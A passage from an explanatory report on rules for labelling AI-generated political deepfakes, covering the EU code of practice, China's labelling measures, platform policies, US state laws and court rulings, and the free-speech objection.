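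The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to comply. Independent experts published the final text in June, and the European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply, while others must prove that their own methods are adequate.

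Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that no single marking technique is good enough for most online content. Providers who sign the code must therefore use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. In its reading of the code, IPTC, a standards body for the news media, notes that they must also leave existing marks in place where feasible and forbid users to remove them.

For deepfake videos, signatories must show an icon with the letters "AI" at the start, after interruptions such as advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals. The video of James Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis would not have met this standard because its notice appeared at the 20-second mark.

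The EU's free icons add the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests, explicit wording made the icons clearer and easier to notice, but the tests do not show whether people draw the right conclusion from the icons. The code's drafters intended the icon to tell people about a video's origin, not its trustworthiness. However, people in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues trusted true claims less when a label appeared.

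Under guidelines the European Commission (2026) issued in July, content can count as a deepfake even if the people or events it shows are invented, as long as they could plausibly exist. A realistic scene of invented migrants attacking an invented child therefore needs a label, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

The guidelines also exempt private individuals from labelling deepfakes they make and post on social media, provided the activity is purely personal. The generator must still add its hidden marks. Obvious satire needs disclosure, but the maker can place the notice where it does not spoil the work.

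### China and the platforms

China places more of the duty on platforms. Its *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when they find it. If it is missing but the person posting declares that AI was involved, the platform describes the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

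This catches some fakes made with tools that add no marks, whereas the EU's labelling duty relies on users to disclose them. But detection software makes mistakes, so some genuine footage will be labelled "suspected", which could give a politician an official-looking reason to dismiss a real recording.

Elsewhere, platforms have mostly written their own rules. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) dates Meta's approach to labelling AI content to February 2024. YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic synthetic content in March 2024, and TikTok began labelling uploads that carry C2PA records in May. Google and Meta also introduced disclosure rules for political ads in late 2023 and early 2024. Rules that depend on uploaders being honest are least effective against people who intend to deceive.

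### American laws and the courts

The United States has no federal rule on deepfakes in election ads. The closest measure is a February 2024 ruling by the Federal Communications Commission that AI-generated voices in automated phone calls count as "artificial" under an existing law. The ruling lets the commission penalise the callers. *Deepfake Crackdowns* reports that the commission then proposed a multi-million-dollar fine over such calls in New Hampshire.

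By August 2026, laws on AI deepfakes in elections were in effect in 29 US states, and courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Most of the laws require a disclosure. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year.

The Texas ban covers the last 30 days before an election. It applies to a video made "with the intent to deceive" that shows a real person doing something that did not happen, if the maker also means to injure a candidate or influence the result. The Citizens for Sanity ads against Talarico fall outside the ban because the group published them in June, long before that period. Even within the period, a parody in which a candidate sings a show tune might not count as intended to deceive.

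The disclosure laws differ in wording. Vermont's law, which applies in the 90 days before an election, requires a notice that the media "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur," according to State and Federal Communications (2026). This seems better than a bare AI label because it tells viewers what is false. Labels that called content misleading also reduced belief more than labels that only described how it was made.

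Courts have struck down stricter rules in California. Christopher Kohls, who made the video in which an imitation of Kamala Harris calls herself a "deep state puppet", sued over a 2024 law against distributing materially deceptive election content. A federal judge blocked the law that October. The court later struck it down as too broad, suggesting that the state could instead target "false speech that causes legally cognizable harms," such as voter intimidation, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. A companion law that required platforms to block such content was struck down in August 2025.

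Disclosure rules looked safer, but in September 2026 a federal judge, Susan Watters, found that Montana's law requiring disclaimers on negative political ads with AI content probably violates the First Amendment (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). The ruling stopped the state from enforcing the law against a former legislator and a political committee during the 2026 election (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026). A rule that covers only negative ads is probably harder to defend than one that covers all of them, since it treats criticism differently from praise.

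California and Hawaii have turned to laws that do not single out elections. Part of California's AI Transparency Act, which requires disclosures on AI-generated images, took effect in August 2026. Hawaii now bans deepfakes in ads without the consent of the person shown.

### Which harms the rules reach

The table applies the European rules to cases from earlier sections, as if each had happened in the EU in December 2026. The "platform measure" is a provision of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It lists prominent markings on deceptive media among the steps the largest platforms may take to reduce risks. Unlike the AI Act, this provision applies regardless of the tool used to make the media.

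| Case | Must the maker label it? | Does the platform measure cover it? | Could a signed camera record help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chief posts a video of Péter Magyar announcing pension cuts | Yes | Yes | Only by authenticating Magyar's real statements |
| Unknown account posts Catherine Connolly's fake withdrawal | Only if the maker acted professionally | Yes | Only by authenticating her denial |
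| Slowed clip of Nancy Pelosi | No | Yes | Yes, if the original has one to compare |
| Old war footage with a false caption | No | No | Yes, it could show the date |
| Mubarak Ardol calls a genuine leaked recording AI-made | No | No | Yes, if the recording device signed it |

The AI Act's labelling duty works best on the Magyar video, which had a known publisher and could have fooled people. It does much less about anonymous fakes, because an authority has to find the maker before it can fine anyone. It doesn't cover cheapfakes, although these crude edits harmed politicians about as much as deepfakes with the same message. The Digital Services Act is a better model for cheapfakes, but it leaves out unedited footage with a false caption because that footage is neither generated nor manipulated.

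Labels are also the wrong remedy for harm that does not depend on deception. Fake speeches lowered ratings of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma even though viewers mostly doubted the speeches. A campaign can label a fake video of its opponent in a straitjacket, comply fully with the transparency rule and keep much of the effect. A consent rule like Hawaii's targets this harm more directly because it applies whether or not anyone believed the video. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a label does not excuse a breach of other laws, such as those that protect a person's image or voice.

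Hidden marks have a clear speed advantage over fact-checks. A platform can look for a watermark as soon as someone uploads a video, while a fact-checker has to notice the video, investigate it and publish. A correction published a day after the slowed Pelosi clip appeared would have come too late for perhaps half of its early audience. But a watermark check would have missed that clip, which had no AI mark, and would also miss a deepfake made with a tool that adds none. Newsrooms and election offices still need people ready to check suspicious videos quickly, especially in the last days of a campaign.

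Signed records are better suited to countering false denials than any of the other harms. They do not have to reach every voter, because a journalist can check the record and report the result. *The Generative AI Paradox* recommends starting with material whose authenticity matters most, such as official announcements, widely seen news and election information. If a broadcaster signs its footage of a rally, it is harder for a politician to claim that AI invented the crowd.

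The hardest cases for provenance rules are the hidden-camera and leaked recordings that politicians have most reason to deny. The people who make them may have old phones or need to stay anonymous. The C2PA standard does not require a provenance record to name anyone, and an organisation can remove identifying details and sign the edited version. But WITNESS warned that there is disagreement about what counts as personal data in signed metadata, so a source in danger has a reason to leave the record out.

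### The free-speech objection

In the United States, the main objection is that these laws restrict political speech, which has strong constitutional protection. According to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present*, such laws must serve a compelling purpose and restrict as little expression as necessary. Mockery and exaggeration are ordinary in campaigns, and officials could use a ban against their critics. Even a compulsory notice can interfere with a joke, and the consultants' experiment described earlier found that notices lowered approval of ads that contained no AI.

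There is no proof that a deepfake has ever changed an election result, which strengthens the objection to a broad ban. A state would struggle to justify such a ban by arguing that deepfakes change election results.

Supporters reply that more speech, the usual remedy for false speech, needs time to work. Public Citizen's *Tracker* makes this argument about a fake released hours before a vote, and notes that the state laws have passed with bipartisan support. The argument justifies a ban for a short period before an election better than a year-round ban, though early voting is a reason to lengthen that period.

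Another reply defends disclosure rules on the grounds that a notice about AI leaves campaigns free to publish whatever they like. As the R Street Institute points out, campaigns already have to state who paid for many of their ads. This argument does not always succeed in court, as the Montana ruling shows. It is also weaker if the notice does little good, which may be true of a plain AI label.

The California judge's suggestion points to a narrower law, limited to false statements that cause a specific harm. A fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn, or that voting has moved to another day, could cause people to lose their vote and contains no opinion to protect. Such a law would cover the Connolly video but not Talarico's musical number. Signing genuine footage avoids the constitutional problem as long as it remains voluntary, because it restricts nobody's speech.
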